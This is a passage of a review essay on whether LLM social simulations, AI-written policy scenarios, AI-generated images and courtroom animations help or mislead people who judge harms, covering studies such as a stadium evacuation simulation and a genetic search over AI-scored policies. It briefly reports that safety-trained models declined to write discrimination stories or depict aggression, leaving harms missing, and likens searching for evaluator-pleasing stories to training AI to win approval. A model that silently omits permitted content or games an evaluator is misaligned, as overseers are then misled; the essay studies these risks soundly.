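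*LLM Agents as Social Scientists* (2026) reports that simulated answers vary 20 to 300 times less than people's do. Modelling particular individuals doesn't yet solve this. Gupta (2026), in *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research*, describes a study in which "digital twins" failed to replicate the views of the people they were modelled on.

*Integrating LLM in Agent-Based Social Simulation* (Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues, 2025) raises the possibility that simulated agents will refuse to act aggressively where real people would, because developers train language models to be harmless. A simulation could then fail to show the harm that the overseer is looking for.

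### Does the simulation beat "no effect"?

The obvious naive baseline for an intervention is to predict that it will have no effect. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?*, compared GPT-4's predictions in the 70-experiment archive with this baseline. They counted a prediction as a match if they could be statistically confident that it lay within 0.2 standard deviations of the real effect, a small difference by the usual convention.

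GPT-4 matched 58 of 156 effects, but a simulation that ignored the messages and had the same amount of random noise would have matched about 61. Many of the real effects were so small that a prediction of zero was close enough to count as a match, including 42 of the 58 that GPT-4 matched. The evidence that GPT-4 was responding to the messages comes from its other 16 matches, where the simulation that ignored the messages would have matched only one or two.

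Correcting for exaggeration makes GPT-4's predictions much more accurate. Bickley says that GPT-4 estimated effects at about twice their real size. Its raw predictions had only 10% less squared error than predicting zero every time. After Shao and colleagues rescaled each prediction by a factor learned from the other studies, the reduction was 66%. The correlation between predicted and real effects would not have shown the exaggeration, because halving every prediction leaves the correlation unchanged.

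Halving every simulated effect would not reliably correct the predictions, because simulations can also underestimate real effects. Shao and colleagues also tested Claude Sonnet 5.5, a much newer model, on an experiment that told Americans that 79% of their compatriots want people to try to fight global warming. The real participants' beliefs about what other people think and do moved by 0.351 standard deviations. The simulated participants' beliefs moved by only 0.065, so halving that figure would have increased the error.

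The same team also simulated groups of five people who had to pool what they knew, with or without an AI facilitator. In real groups, the facilitator increased the number of facts brought up, out of 30, by 2.9. In simulated groups, it increased the number by 1.0 when the model was Sonnet and by 1.4 when it was Qwen, but reduced it by 1.8 when it was Mistral. Sonnet's groups had little room to improve because they already brought up 27 of the 30 facts without the facilitator.

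### What a good fit leaves open

*LLM Social-Simulation Agents in the Wild Cannot Serve as Social Scientific Evidence* accepts that the predictions can be good, but argues that this doesn't justify replacing people with agents. The same result could come from patterns the model retrieves from its training data, the role it acts out from its prompt, the agents' interaction, or any mixture of these. Identifying the source requires evidence that rules out the alternatives, which a good fit to past data doesn't provide.

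A simulation can match past data and still mispredict the effect of a new policy. Suppose a simulated social network reproduces how a real rumour spread last year, and an overseer wants to know what would happen if users could forward a message only five times. If the simulated rumour spreads because agents pass it to each other, the limit should slow it down. But the simulation would fit last year's data equally well if the agents gossiped because their personas include gossiping, or if the model were reproducing a curve from a published study. In those cases, the limit might have no effect in the simulation, or the wrong effect.

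*Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026) proposes changing the supposed cause inside the simulation, measuring the effect, and checking whether the effect persists with different models and wordings. This can show what drives the simulation, but human data is still needed to link those findings to real people.

Rule-based models also have an identification problem, because different rules can produce the same pattern. *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (2026) similarly argues that entirely different internal mechanisms in language models can produce the same behaviour.

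The identification argument is weaker against forecasts than against explanations. Ashokkumar and colleagues tested GPT-4's predictions of the effects directly, including effects that were unpublished. An overseer choosing between two announcements much like those in their archive can reasonably use that track record without knowing how GPT-4 makes its predictions. The record is far less helpful for untried kinds of intervention, and new AI deployments are often untried.

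### Thirteen thousand agents leave a stadium

*What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* (Li, Das and Shirado, 2025) gives an unusually detailed account of officials using a simulated population. The researchers worked for 16 months with a university's emergency preparedness team, mainly with five of its members, who wrote and carried out real evacuation procedures. Most experiments on simulations test students or members of the public instead.

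The officials were worried about misinformation, so the first version had 100 agents reading and passing on lockdown announcements. The officials agreed that the subject was important but doubted the simulation because they had no way to check it, since much of the real conversation would happen in private channels. The two sides settled instead on the graduation ceremony, which takes place every year and is open for anyone to watch.

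The second version put 500 student agents in a simplified stadium. Officials objected that it lacked aisles, people with disabilities and volunteer coordinators. After the researchers added these and raised the number of agents to 3,000, the officials began using the simulation for planning. One director saw that the simulated crowd jammed well before the exits, because agents chose distant exits and collided on the way. The director used this to think about where volunteers should stand. The team then used recordings of the simulation to train volunteers for the May 2025 ceremony.

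At that ceremony, the researchers saw that more than half the attendees were family and friends, and that the worst congestion came when graduates went to find them. Until then, the simulation had contained no families, so the volunteers had trained without them.

The final version of the simulation had about 13,000 agents, including families. GPT-4.1 chose each agent's destination and wrote its messages, while written rules moved the agents through the crowd. Taillandier and colleagues recommend this kind of hybrid because the rule-based part can still be inspected. In June, officials judged that the simulation of a routine exit matched their experience, and in August the team used the simulation to compare plans for severe weather and a bomb threat.

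They measured how long 80% of the agents took to get out. Moving the volunteers made little difference, but opening an unused exit in the northwest corner cut the time by 23%. The proposal to open the exit went to a formal feasibility review. The officials adopted two other proposals: training volunteers to direct distant groups as well as nearby ones during a localised threat, and using different procedures for different emergencies.

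Li and colleagues identify five mechanisms that made the simulation useful. One of these, the "validation filter," is the officials' refusal to rely on anything they couldn't check, which ended the misinformation project. Details of the setting mattered as much as the agents did. In a vaguely described stadium, the agents still behaved fluently, which made the simulation look relevant without showing where it stopped being reliable.

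Another mechanism is that the simulation and the officials' requirements developed together. The simulation was most useful for decisions the officials could make themselves, such as those about training, and less useful for bomb threats, where the police take command. The other two mechanisms, the "trust bootstrap" and the "fix-it" response, have wider implications for oversight.

### When should trust carry over?

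In the trust bootstrap, officials check a simulation against an ordinary event, then become willing to use it for events nobody has observed. One director said the simulation "mirrored the 20 minutes" of the real exit from graduation, which gave the team "some baseline trust". The study shows that this trust carried over to simulations of bomb threats, but it doesn't show whether that was justified.

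The check on the routine exit was fairly weak. Officials compared the simulation with their own experience and did not require it to match any particular figure. The researchers had also rebuilt the simulation after watching the ceremony they then compared it with. Predicting the next year's ceremony in advance would have been a fairer test.

Even a perfect match with everyday behavior would cover only part of what an emergency simulation needs. The aisles and family seating would be the same in a storm, but we can't infer from a father's behavior on an ordinary afternoon whether he would head for the exit or look for his daughter when frightened. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they never observed people under threat, and that fear and authority might change how a crowd coordinates.

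Officials therefore have the most reason to trust conclusions that depend mainly on the parts of the simulation they have checked. The conclusion that opening the northwest exit helps is a fairly good example. The exit is close to the main jam between students and families, and opening it helped in both emergencies unless the threat was near that exit. A sensitivity analysis could test this further by varying how many agents look for relatives. Officials have much less reason to trust a prediction that one announcement would calm the crowd better than another, because it depends almost entirely on how GPT-4.1 portrays frightened people.

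Li and Ji's results are another reason for caution, because in their data realistic answers barely indicated whether a simulation would get the effect of a treatment right. A routine exit is a bit like the control group in an experiment, and an emergency is like the treatment. The parallel is loose, since much of an evacuation depends on geometry and climate attitudes do not, but it applies quite well to the part of the simulation that the language model supplies.

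Shao and colleagues add that applying a validation to a new use requires explicit links between the original test, the population, the model's configuration and that use. They also require a new check after any model update. For the stadium, that would mean at least repeating the routine comparison if a newer model replaced GPT-4.1. Drills could provide a partial check on emergency behaviour. Li and colleagues suggest using them to see whether training with the simulation changes what volunteers do.

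The study did not measure whether the officials' decisions became more accurate, or whether the new procedures would make anyone safer. It also did not compare the officials with a team that planned without the simulation or used an older rule-based crowd model instead. The study is good evidence that officials will act on a simulation they helped to build, but it does not show how often they would be right to do so.

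### What officials noticed when the simulation was wrong

The study's most encouraging finding is that specialists who saw the simulation raised points that had not come up when the researchers first asked what it should include. This finding does not depend on the simulation being accurate. When one specialist saw every agent moving at the same speed, the specialist asked about people with disabilities, who might need an exit with a ramp. Another pointed out that each graduate would probably have at least two relatives there, and a colleague added that families would arrange to meet at landmarks, such as the goal post.

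Li and colleagues call this the fix-it response. Experienced people often can't list everything that matters in their work, but they quickly notice when something is missing. The effect may be a little smaller than it looks, because these remarks came from the two officials who weren't in the early formal interviews. But one of the three who had been interviewed also remembered something new when shown the simulation, a bleacher section that held several thousand people and had fewer volunteers.

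This suggests showing officials a rough simulation early and asking what is missing, as Li and colleagues recommend. The knowledge comes from the officials, so errors in the simulation do little harm as long as everyone treats it as a draft. The simulation also seems to have added something to the team's usual tabletop exercises, where one official said everyone is a "blank human" who behaves the same way. It is unknown whether a floor plan or a written scenario would have drawn out the same objections.

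People can correct a simulation's mistakes only if they have enough experience to recognise them. Everyone on the team knew what families do at a graduation, but hardly anyone has seen a bomb threat at one, so agents that behave wrongly in that scenario could easily look right.

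## How do AI-written scenarios and AI-made images change judgements of harm?

An overseer who reads a story about a harm or looks at a picture of one usually has nothing to compare it with, whereas the emergency planners could compare their simulated crowd with a real graduation. In experiments, such depictions sometimes shifted opinion, but several had no detectable effect and one kind may have backfired. The participants were all members of the public, mostly from online survey panels, and none of the experiments tested whether their judgements became more accurate.

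### Rating a law through stories about it

In *Simulating Policy Impacts*, Barnett, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2024) wanted a cheap way to explore which harms a law might reduce, and chose Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act as their example. The article requires AI providers to mark generated content so that software can detect it. Anyone who publishes a deepfake, or AI-written text on a matter of public interest, must disclose that an AI made it. Such text is exempt if a human has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

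The team started from an existing list of 50 harms that generative AI might cause in the news. For each harm, GPT-4 wrote three stories of about 300 words, set in the United States in 2029. The team then gave GPT-4 the text of Article 50 and asked it to rewrite each story as if that law were in force. The prompts told GPT-4 not to propose solutions or comment on whether the law worked. Two of the researchers checked whether the stories showed the intended harms, and dropped 11 harms for which GPT-4 kept writing about something else. That left 117 pairs of stories.

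The raters were 234 US residents from Prolific, an online research panel. Each read three pairs, and six people rated each pair. They scored both versions from 1 to 5 on severity, plausibility, magnitude (how many people the harm could affect) and how specific the harm was to vulnerable people. Half saw the rewritten story first.

The original stories averaged 3.66 for severity, and the versions rewritten to include the law scored 0.38 lower. Magnitude ratings fell by 0.23. Plausibility was 3.94 and hardly changed. The results varied a good deal by type of harm.

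| Type of harm | Number of harms covered | Change in severity |
|---|---|---|
| Legal rights (copyright only) | 1 | −0.89 |
| Autonomy | 2 | −0.72 |
| Labour | 5 | −0.63 |
| Political | 4 | −0.56 |
| Well-being | 2 | −0.44 |
| Trustworthiness | 5 | −0.36 |
| Media quality | 12 | −0.34 |
| Education, security, social cohesion | 8 | None statistically significant |

The largest change is based on only three stories, all about copyright. The severity of one harm, "media fatigue", rose by 0.22 after the law. This rise could be due to chance, but it makes sense because labels give tired readers one more thing to process.

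GPT-4's stories also left out some harms. It never produced an adequate story about discrimination, and the researchers suspect that its safety training interfered. When they asked for stories about well-being in general, nine out of ten concerned mental harm and none concerned physical harm. An overseer who relied only on such stories could easily assume that a missing harm is a low risk, when the model may just fail to write about it.

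### What the ratings measure

In one story, a reader named Mary feels trapped in partisan AI-written news. In the rewritten version, "AI-generated" labels lead her to question what she reads and look for human-written articles that disagree with it. Raters scored the original 4.67 for severity and the rewritten version two points lower. But GPT-4 wrote Mary's response to the labels into the plot, so these scores don't show whether real readers would respond the same way, which an overseer would want to know.

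The same thing happens in a story about a fabricated scandal that forces a candidate out of a race. After the law, the false article carries a tag, and everyone pays attention to a human fact-check. If GPT-4 had written that most people scrolled past the tag, the severity rating would probably have barely changed, even though the law was the same. The ratings therefore measure GPT-4's story about Article 50. They reflect the law's real effect only to the extent that the story is right about it, and raters could not check that.

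At least one story seems to get the law wrong. In it, an AI news service called ODYSSEY reports a thriving job market while the heroine's brother can't find work. In the rewritten version, she trusts articles tagged "AI-generated" because she knows humans have reviewed them. This is roughly the reverse of Article 50, under which human review is a reason a publisher may leave the tag off.

Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that the stories mostly show a best case, in which somebody enforces the law effectively. They suggest using the ratings to decide which policies deserve a proper trial. This would work if GPT-4's stories were equally optimistic about every type of harm, because the optimism wouldn't change the ranking, but there is no particular reason to expect that. It may be easier to write a satisfying scene in which a label exposes a fake scandal than one in which a label eases divisions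 in a town.

The study also lacked a control in which GPT-4 rewrote each story under an irrelevant law, such as one on fishing quotas. If severity had also fallen in that control, part of the 0.38 drop would come from the rewriting alone.

### Scoring two billion policies

Two years later, much the same team turned the method into an automated search in *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2026). They took political manipulation, unemployment and media sensationalism from the earlier study. Members of the public had already suggested measures against each of these harms, such as "News publishers should be transparent about any use of AI in stories." A policy can include or omit each of the 31 measures against political manipulation, which gives 2^31 possible policies, or just over 2 billion.

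The program gives each policy a score:

*F* = α*M* − β*C* + γ*D*

*M*, or perceived harm mitigation, is how much raters think a policy reduces a harm. A language model rewrites three stories as if the policy were law. The program then calculates *M* as 0.65 times the fall in severity plus 0.35 times the fall in magnitude, averaged over the stories. For example, if severity fell by 1.6 points and magnitude by 1.4, *M* would be 1.53.

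*C* is cost, which the researchers themselves rated from 1 (affordable within existing budgets) to 3 (needing substantial new money). They marked a measure nonviable if it was legally or technically impossible. *D* is public preference, the product of how much people agreed with a measure (1 to 7) and the priority they gave it (1 to 3). The program puts all the components on a common scale, and the user chooses the weights α, β and γ.

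The formula adds up the costs of all the measures in a policy but averages their public preference scores, and this strongly affects the results. Every extra measure raises the cost, and a less popular one also lowers the average preference score. With equal weights, the search usually chose a single measure.

### A model in place of the raters

Paying people to read stories about millions of policies would have cost too much, so the researchers used o3-mini, a small OpenAI model, both to rewrite the stories and to rate them. They refined its instructions until its scores resembled those of human raters.

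The human ratings were a difficult target because raters rarely agreed. In the 2024 data, agreement between them was only 0.07 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Averaging over enough raters can still give a fairly stable score. If 0.07 is the reliability of a single rater, the standard formula gives a reliability of 0.31 for an average of six raters and 0.73 for 36. The 2024 scores for individual stories were therefore mostly noise, although averages over a whole type of harm are more reliable. For the new study, the team had 109 more people rate 18 stories, with about 36 people rating each story.

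On those 18 stories, o3-mini's ratings correlated with the human ones at 0.79 for severity, 0.71 for magnitude and 0.62 for plausibility. These correlations are respectable, but with so few stories, the true correlation for severity could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.9. The search is also harder than this test, because the model has to rank many versions of the same three stories that differ only in the measures they include. As with OpenAI's forecasts, a high correlation across quite different items is weak evidence that the model can detect small differences between similar ones.

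Language models sometimes rate their own writing too highly. Barnett and colleagues argue that this would inflate every policy's score and so not change the ranking, which is true if the inflation is equal for all policies. They also had two Claude models rate the stories. Claude gave lower scores overall, but the falls in severity and magnitude did not differ significantly from o3-mini's. The falls are therefore less likely to be a quirk of o3-mini, but this check would not reveal a bias that the models share, such as one towards neat endings.

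### How the search works

A genetic algorithm is a search method loosely modelled on evolution. For political manipulation, it starts with 201 random policies and scores them all. It then draws pairs of "parents", favouring those that scored well, and in 80% of cases swaps part of one parent's list of measures with the other's. Each measure in the resulting policies has a 3% chance of switching from included to omitted, or the reverse. The three best policies from the previous round survive unchanged. The program repeats this until the best score has not improved for a set number of rounds.

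A run took a couple of days and cost $60 to $180. The method isn't guaranteed to find the best policy, and two-thirds of the policies it ended with appeared only once. The search space often has fewer than 2 billion policies, because the program excludes nonviable measures whenever cost is a factor. For political manipulation, this leaves 22 measures and about 4.2 million possible combinations of them.

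The table shows averages over the three harms for four of the seven sets of weights.

| What counts in the score | Measures chosen | Fall in severity | Fall in magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived mitigation only | 11 | 1.76 | 1.60 |
| Mitigation and public preference | 7 | 1.73 | 1.63 |
| Mitigation and cost | 3 | 1.67 | 1.49 |
| All three equally | 1 | 1.28 | 1.08 |

Three measures produce 95% of the fall in severity ratings that eleven produce, and a single measure produces 73%. Perhaps a few well-chosen measures really would prevent most of the harm that all eleven would. Or o3-mini may write a happier story whenever it is given any relevant measure, which leaves little for the other ten to improve. Adding a measure known to be useless and seeing how far the ratings fall would help to separate these explanations.

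### What might such a search select for?

A search that maximises perceived mitigation will find policies that make o3-mini write, and then approve of, a reassuring story. Effective policies may do that, but so may policies that are merely easy to dramatise. "News publishers should fact check all content and reject any sensationalized stories" gives the model an obvious scene, with an editor who spikes the bad article. More money for a regulator's inspectors might prevent more harm, but its effects would be slow and spread over thousands of cases, so they would be hard to fit into 300 words about one person. (Training an AI system to win an evaluator's approval carries a similar risk.)

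The search will also favour policies that score well by luck. Suppose that 1,000 policies are equally good, but their scores contain random errors with a standard deviation of 0.2 points. The highest-scoring policy would look about 0.65 points better than average, although it isn't better. This problem affects any search that picks the best of many noisy scores, and a wider search makes it worse.

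The study gives direct evidence that perceived mitigation can favour policies that nobody could carry out. When the researchers gave cost no weight, the program no longer excluded nonviable measures, and 67% of runs chose at least one. One policy against sensationalism had 12 measures, and the experts considered four of them nonviable. One of the four was "The government should make it illegal to use AI to misrepresent the facts." A story can describe a ban like this as working even if nobody could carry it out.

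The experts also rejected a proposal to have social media companies label AI-generated posts. They judged it infeasible because nobody can yet reliably identify all AI-generated content. Article 50 differs because it puts the duty on those who make or publish the content, who know where it came from. Still, given how hard it is to identify AI-generated content, the 2024 stories assumed a lot by having labels appear wherever the plot needed them.

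Barnett and colleagues say that their data reflect "perceived harm mitigation, not actual harm mitigation." They argue that the method only guides further assessment. Policymakers would use it to find promising options, then evaluate those by established methods, with experts removing any that aren't viable. The researchers describe the work as a proof of concept that no policymaker has tested.

This is a good answer to the worry that a government might enact whatever the program recommends, but it is less convincing about the options the program leaves out. A later trial can expose an appealing policy that doesn't work, but effective policies may never reach a trial if they sound dull. Public preference can't correct this, because it is another measure of what people like. Cost and viability show whether a policy is feasible, and no term in the formula measures whether it would reduce the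 harm. A policymaker could reduce this problem by also sending a few low-scoring options for assessment, which would show whether the scores predict the results.

### Pictures of a better street

The best-known success for AI-made images is in transport policy. *AI-generated visuals of car-free US cities help improve support for sustainable policies* (Dubey, Hardy and colleagues, 2024) reports two studies with 3,129 Americans recruited through Prolific. Participants read about a hypothetical bill to expand public transport, widen pavements, and build bus and bike lanes. For each proposal, they saw a picture of a familiar American street as it is now, then a short description of the change, a simple drawing of it, or a photorealistic image that an AI model had made by altering the picture.

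In the first study, average support for the bill was 5.4 out of 10 with the description, 6.0 with the drawing and 6.4 with the AI image. The simple drawing produced more than half of the gain. The extra 0.4 from realism was statistically significant (p = 0.036) but small compared with the standard deviation of individual ratings, which was about 3 points. The pattern was different among the 257 Republicans, whose support was 3.7 with the description, 3.5 with the drawing and 4.8 with the AI image. The share of Republicans willing to sign a petition rose from about 17% to 32.5%.

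The second study used new images and found the same overall pattern, although not all effects among Republicans were significant. Participants also rated how much the bill would improve their own lives, and the average rating was 5.2 with the description and 6.0 with the AI images.

The images contained no evidence for that higher estimate, because they would have looked the same if the bill were certain to run out of money halfway through. Dubey and colleagues set out to raise support and succeeded. Their result is more of a warning for overseers, because a developer could just as easily commission a pleasant picture of its own product at work.

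### Letters from 2050

Vivid writing had less effect in *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2026). American parents read about two possible versions of 2050, one with strong climate policies and one without, both based on the same climate simulator. Some parents read a factual report. Others read letters that GPT-4 had written in the voice of a stranger living in 2050, or of their own child, using the child's name, age and location.

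The stranger's version of the letter increased empathy with people living in 2050 by 0.63 points, and the child's version increased it by 0.54. Neither had a detectable effect on support for a package of climate policies. The estimates were −0.01 and −0.05 on a seven-point scale, and the 95% confidence intervals rule out a rise of more than about 0.2. Parents could also donate a 50-cent bonus to a tree-planting charity. The share who did so was 3 or 4 percentage points higher with the letters, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

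The analysis covers only the 1,654 parents who opened both futures, a restriction the researchers had set in advance. It removed more people from the two letter groups, leaving 515 and 480 parents, compared with 659 in the report group, so the groups may no longer be strictly comparable. But parents who opened both letters were probably more interested than those who didn't. If so, the exclusions should have made the letters look more effective, which makes the lack of an effect more convincing.

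The letters also made the good future seem less likely, by 0.42 points for the stranger's version and 0.30 for the child's. The researchers had not planned this analysis, so the result needs replicating. If it holds up, the format of a pair of contrasting scenarios may change how likely each one seems to overseers. The letters did not make the future feel more vivid than the report did, despite their names and personal detail.

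### Pictures of disaster

*Realistic AI-generated climate disaster images decrease support for climate action* (Bünzli and Eppler, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,580 American adults, again recruited through Prolific. Participants saw a call for climate action, either alone or with an AI-made picture of a disaster such as a flooded city. They then rated on a seven-point scale how willing they were to make personal sacrifices, such as paying more for petrol or meat.

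In the first experiment, average willingness was 4.2 with text alone, 4.6 with a schematic picture and 4.5 with a realistic one. Neither picture was clearly better than text once the researchers adjusted for age, politics and similar factors. The second experiment found no significant effect either. The realistic pictures did arouse more fear, sadness and guilt, which were associated with greater willingness. But they also made people feel pressured, which was associated with anger, counter-arguments and less willingness. Bünzli and Eppler think these two reactions cancelled each other out.

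The third experiment examined how people's beliefs about the picture's origin affected their responses. Willingness was 4.8 with text alone, 4.9 among people who took the picture for a photograph, and 4.3 among those who suspected an AI had made it or weren't sure. It was 4.6 among people who saw the picture with a label disclosing its origin, which was not significantly different from text alone. Only this experiment measured trust in the sender. Trust was about 0.6 points lower when people suspected or knew that the picture was AI-made, but no lower when they believed it was a photograph.

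The paper's title gives suspicion a larger role than the design can support. The researchers assigned the picture and the label at random, but participants formed their own suspicions. People who distrust climate campaigns may be both quicker to suspect a fake and less willing to make sacrifices, so the suspicion may not have caused the reluctance. Comparing whole groups is safer. If the three groups were about equal in size, all those who saw the unlabelled picture averaged roughly 4.5, against 4.8 for text alone. This suggests that the picture itself lowered scores somewhat in this experiment, although the same realistic pictures had no significant effect in the second one.

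*Seeing Is Believing?* (Verdi, Moeini-Jazani and Schwarz, 2025) reports four studies in which disclosing the use of AI in environmental appeals reduced perceived climate risk and supportive behaviour.

### Photographs and maps of floods

The experiment closest to an overseer's task used ordinary news images. For *The Influence of Flooding Imagery and Party Cues on Perceived Threat*, Hart, Feldman and colleagues (2023) gave 4,408 American adults a news story about flooding with either a vivid photograph, such as one of a flooded house, a statistical map of flood risk, or no image. The photographs made flooding seem more threatening, but the maps had no significant effect. According to Rutgers' summary of the study, *Analyzing Impact of Climate Flooding Images and Political Cues in News Coverage*, the effects were small. The images had no overall effect on how threatening climate change seemed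 or on whether people intended to take political action.

The photographs seem to have influenced people more because they were vivid, even though the maps were more informative. A map shows where floods are likely, while a photograph of one flooded house shows only that floods happen, which everyone knows. Feldman suggests that people may find the maps hard to interpret.

The maps may, however, have improved individual judgements without changing the average. A good risk map should worry people on a flood plain and reassure people on a hill, and these effects could cancel out. Checking this would require comparing each person's answer with the flood risk where they live.

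### Why the results differ

Bünzli and Eppler point out that the car-free streets showed a benefit, while the disaster pictures showed a threat. Their measurements give some support to the idea that this difference matters, since people who saw the realistic disasters felt more pressured. But the flood photographs also showed a threat, and they made people more worried about floods.

Disclosure may explain part of the difference. Dubey and colleagues did not tell participants that an AI had made their images, and people were probably less likely to suspect it at the time. But disclosure can't explain all of the difference, because the images in the first two disaster experiments weren't labelled either, and realism still showed no clear benefit.

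The outcome measured probably matters at least as much. Supporting an imaginary bill costs nothing, so it is easier than giving up even 50 cents. The flood photographs changed how people felt about floods but not their broader views on climate change or their plans to act. In the disaster experiments, concern about climate risk was already high in every group, so there was little room for a picture to raise it. The comparison groups also differed, since the letters were tested against a full factual report on the same two futures and the AI-made streets against only a brief description.

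Nobody has varied all of these factors in one experiment, so any ranking of them is partly guesswork. A direct test would depict the same policy as a benefit or a threat, with and without a label, and measure perceived harm and willingness to act.

The flood result is probably the most relevant to overseers, because they judge how serious a harm is and don't usually pay to prevent it themselves. The resistance that Bünzli and Eppler found may also be weaker in someone who restricts another organisation's product and gives up nothing personally. Distrust of the sender could easily be stronger, since the sender may be a developer seeking approval or a campaigner opposing it.

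### Did anyone's judgement become more accurate?

None of these studies tested whether people's judgements became more accurate. The transport bill was hypothetical, so there was no correct level of support, and no one knows the true severity of a story set in 2029. In the letter and disaster experiments, the main outcomes were support, donations and willingness to make sacrifices, which can't be right or wrong the way an estimate can. The studies also report no measure of calibration. How sure people feel is a separate problem, which animation may make worse.

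*Addressing Climate Action Misperceptions with Generative AI* (2026) asked participants a question with a known answer. Researchers recruited 1,201 people who were worried about climate change and had some of them discuss the effects of everyday actions with a language model. Participants then ranked 14 actions by how much each would cut their own emissions, and these rankings can be scored against published estimates. The study tested conversation rather than stories or pictures, but the same approach would work for harm scenarios. Researchers could give two groups of overseers reports on the same past deployments, add AI-written scenarios for only one group, and compare how well each group tells harmful deployments from harmless ones.

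## Do animations and realistic displays make people overconfident?

Watching an animation of an event sometimes makes people overconfident about it, but less reliably than many lawyers and psychologists have assumed. The clearest evidence for this effect comes from students who judged short clips of road accidents. But student juries who saw animations as part of a four-hour trial reached much the same verdicts as juries who didn't, and later researchers could not reproduce two well-known findings about the persuasive power of pictures.

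The tested setting most like an overseer's is the courtroom, where jurors also have to make a decision after watching an animated reconstruction that someone else commissioned. Unlike an overseer approving a new system, a jury usually knows how the event ended.

### Knowing how the crash ended

Hindsight bias is the tendency, after learning an outcome, to overestimate how easy it was to foresee. Roese, Fessel and colleagues (2006), in *The Propensity Effect*, tested whether animation makes this bias worse. According to the University of Illinois News Bureau's *Computer animations used in court colored by bias, researchers say*, they showed 117 undergraduates reconstructions of highway accidents that an animation firm had prepared for real court cases. In one 19-second reconstruction, a car pulled out to pass an 18-wheeler and hit an oncoming truck. Some students watched the animation, and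 others got text and diagrams.

Within each format, some students saw only normal traffic, some also saw the driver's error, and some saw everything including the crash. The researchers told the last group to answer as if they had not seen the crash. All the students then estimated how likely various outcomes were, from no accident to the serious one that had happened. Hindsight bias is how much more likely the crash seemed to students who knew about it than to students who had seen only the early part. It was more than twice as large with animation as with text and diagrams.

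Surprisingly, students in the same experiment who watched the animation only up to the moment before the crash thought a crash was more likely than any other group did, including the students who had watched it happen. The researchers called this the propensity effect. It did not occur with text and diagrams, or when the story stopped well before the crash.

Both effects can occur together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people who see only normal traffic put the chance of a crash at 20%, people who see the whole animation say 50%, and people whose animation stops just before the impact say 65%. The hindsight bias is then 30 points and the propensity effect is 15.

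Roese and Vohs (2010), in *The Visualization Trap*, report that the propensity effect vanished when people paged through still photos of the same traffic situations. They think movement causes the effect. But the stills also let people go at their own pace, so time to think could be part of the explanation.

Hindsight bias matters most when an overseer reviews an incident and must decide whether the developer should have foreseen it. Before a release, the propensity effect is more relevant. A council that watches a simulated delivery robot roll towards a wheelchair user may feel certain it will block her way, even if the real robot would stop.

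But the propensity effect isn't clear evidence of overconfidence. The clips all came from real accidents, so the students who gave the highest estimates were, if anything, closest to the truth. To test for overconfidence, researchers would need to include clips of near misses and see whether people who watched animations also predicted crashes that didn't happen. The evidence on hindsight bias is easier to interpret, because the students were supposed to ignore the outcome and could not. But 117 students divided among two formats and three stopping points would give only about 20 per group, which is not many for such a widely quoted result.

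The university's press release also goes further than the experiment it describes, quoting Roese as saying that animation makes people more punitive and more likely to impose harsh penalties. The students estimated probabilities, and nothing in the description suggests that they chose penalties.

Norris (2014), in *The influence of computer generated animations on juror decision making*, relays the researchers' explanation for why animation would strengthen hindsight bias: a clear animation is easy to bring to mind, and people mistake this ease for a sign that they could have foreseen the event. Fessel and Roese (2011), in *Hindsight bias, visual aids, and legal decision making*, add that visual reconstructions can hide gaps in the underlying data. For example, an animator has to pick a single speed for a truck, even if a written report could only put it somewhere between 30 and 50 miles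 per hour.

There may be an easy way to reduce hindsight bias, although experts disagree about how well it works. Roese and Vohs (2012) conclude that the bias shrinks when people consider other explanations for what happened, but Norris says that asking people to consider alternative scenarios has made only a minimal difference.

### When the animation is wrong

The strongest test of an animation's influence is to show people one that conflicts with the other evidence. Norris describes an early experiment of this kind, in which Saul Kassin and Megan Dunn (1997) asked mock jurors to decide whether someone had fallen or jumped from a building. A person who jumps tends to land further out, so the body's position was a clue, but the jurors had a poor grasp of how falling bodies behave. An animation could move them towards the answer that the body's position supported, or away from it.

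Kassin and Dunn found that animations had both "facilitative and prejudicial effects" on jurors. Those who couldn't work out the physics relied on the animation, so they did well only when it was right. An overseer who can't check a simulation is in much the same position.

A more recent mock trial, for second-degree murder, produced a similar result. The 238 undergraduates who took part read a transcript and heard the defendant's testimony, either alone, with still images, or with an animation of his version of events. The animation multiplied the odds of acquittal by about five. If 30% of jurors would have acquitted him without the animation, about 69% would acquit him with it. The animation had this effect across two versions of the trial, one in which other testimony supported the defendant's story and one in which it did not.

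The animation made jurors more lenient but no better at telling a well-supported story from a poorly supported one. The reassuring simulation in the earlier example of a hundred deployments had the same effect.

A picture may sway people even when they know it is only an illustration. Park and Lee (2020), in *Effects of Computer-Generated Visual Evidence on Mock Jurors’ Legal Judgments*, report that visual evidence led people to find a defendant more liable, even though they could distinguish pictures that illustrated testimony from pictures that were themselves evidence. This was a conference poster whose short abstract gives no effect sizes, so it deserves little weight on its own.

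### Verdicts that moved, and some that didn't

Most courtroom experiments measure only persuasion. They record whether the verdict changed, and there is no correct verdict to compare it with.

In *The Impact of Computer Animation Presented in Civil Versus Criminal Trials*, Wheeler and Hartley (2023) gave 222 undergraduates a short written case about an SUV driver who pulled out of a parking lot and ran over a cyclist. Some judged a criminal charge of reckless driving, and others a civil claim for damages. An expert testified that the driver could have avoided the cyclist, and the testimony came with no pictures, still images, or an animation.

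| Visual evidence | Found guilty (criminal case) | Sided with the cyclist (civil case) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.2% | 55.6% |
| Still images | 62.8% | 55.9% |
| Animation | 75.0% | 60.5% |

In the criminal case, the results for animation differed statistically significantly from those for no pictures, but not from those for still images, so the experiment doesn't show that movement added anything. None of the differences in the civil case were significant.

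Wheeler and Hartley suggest that animation matters more in criminal trials because the standard of proof is higher, so more jurors still need convincing. Their figures don't fit this explanation well. Among students who saw the animation, 75% found the driver guilty beyond reasonable doubt, but only 60.5% sided with the cyclist on the balance of probabilities. Anyone convinced to the higher standard should also be convinced to the lower one. The legal questions weren't identical, but with about 37 students per group, the most likely explanation is that chance inflated the 75%. The study appeared in a journal of undergraduate research and needs replicating.

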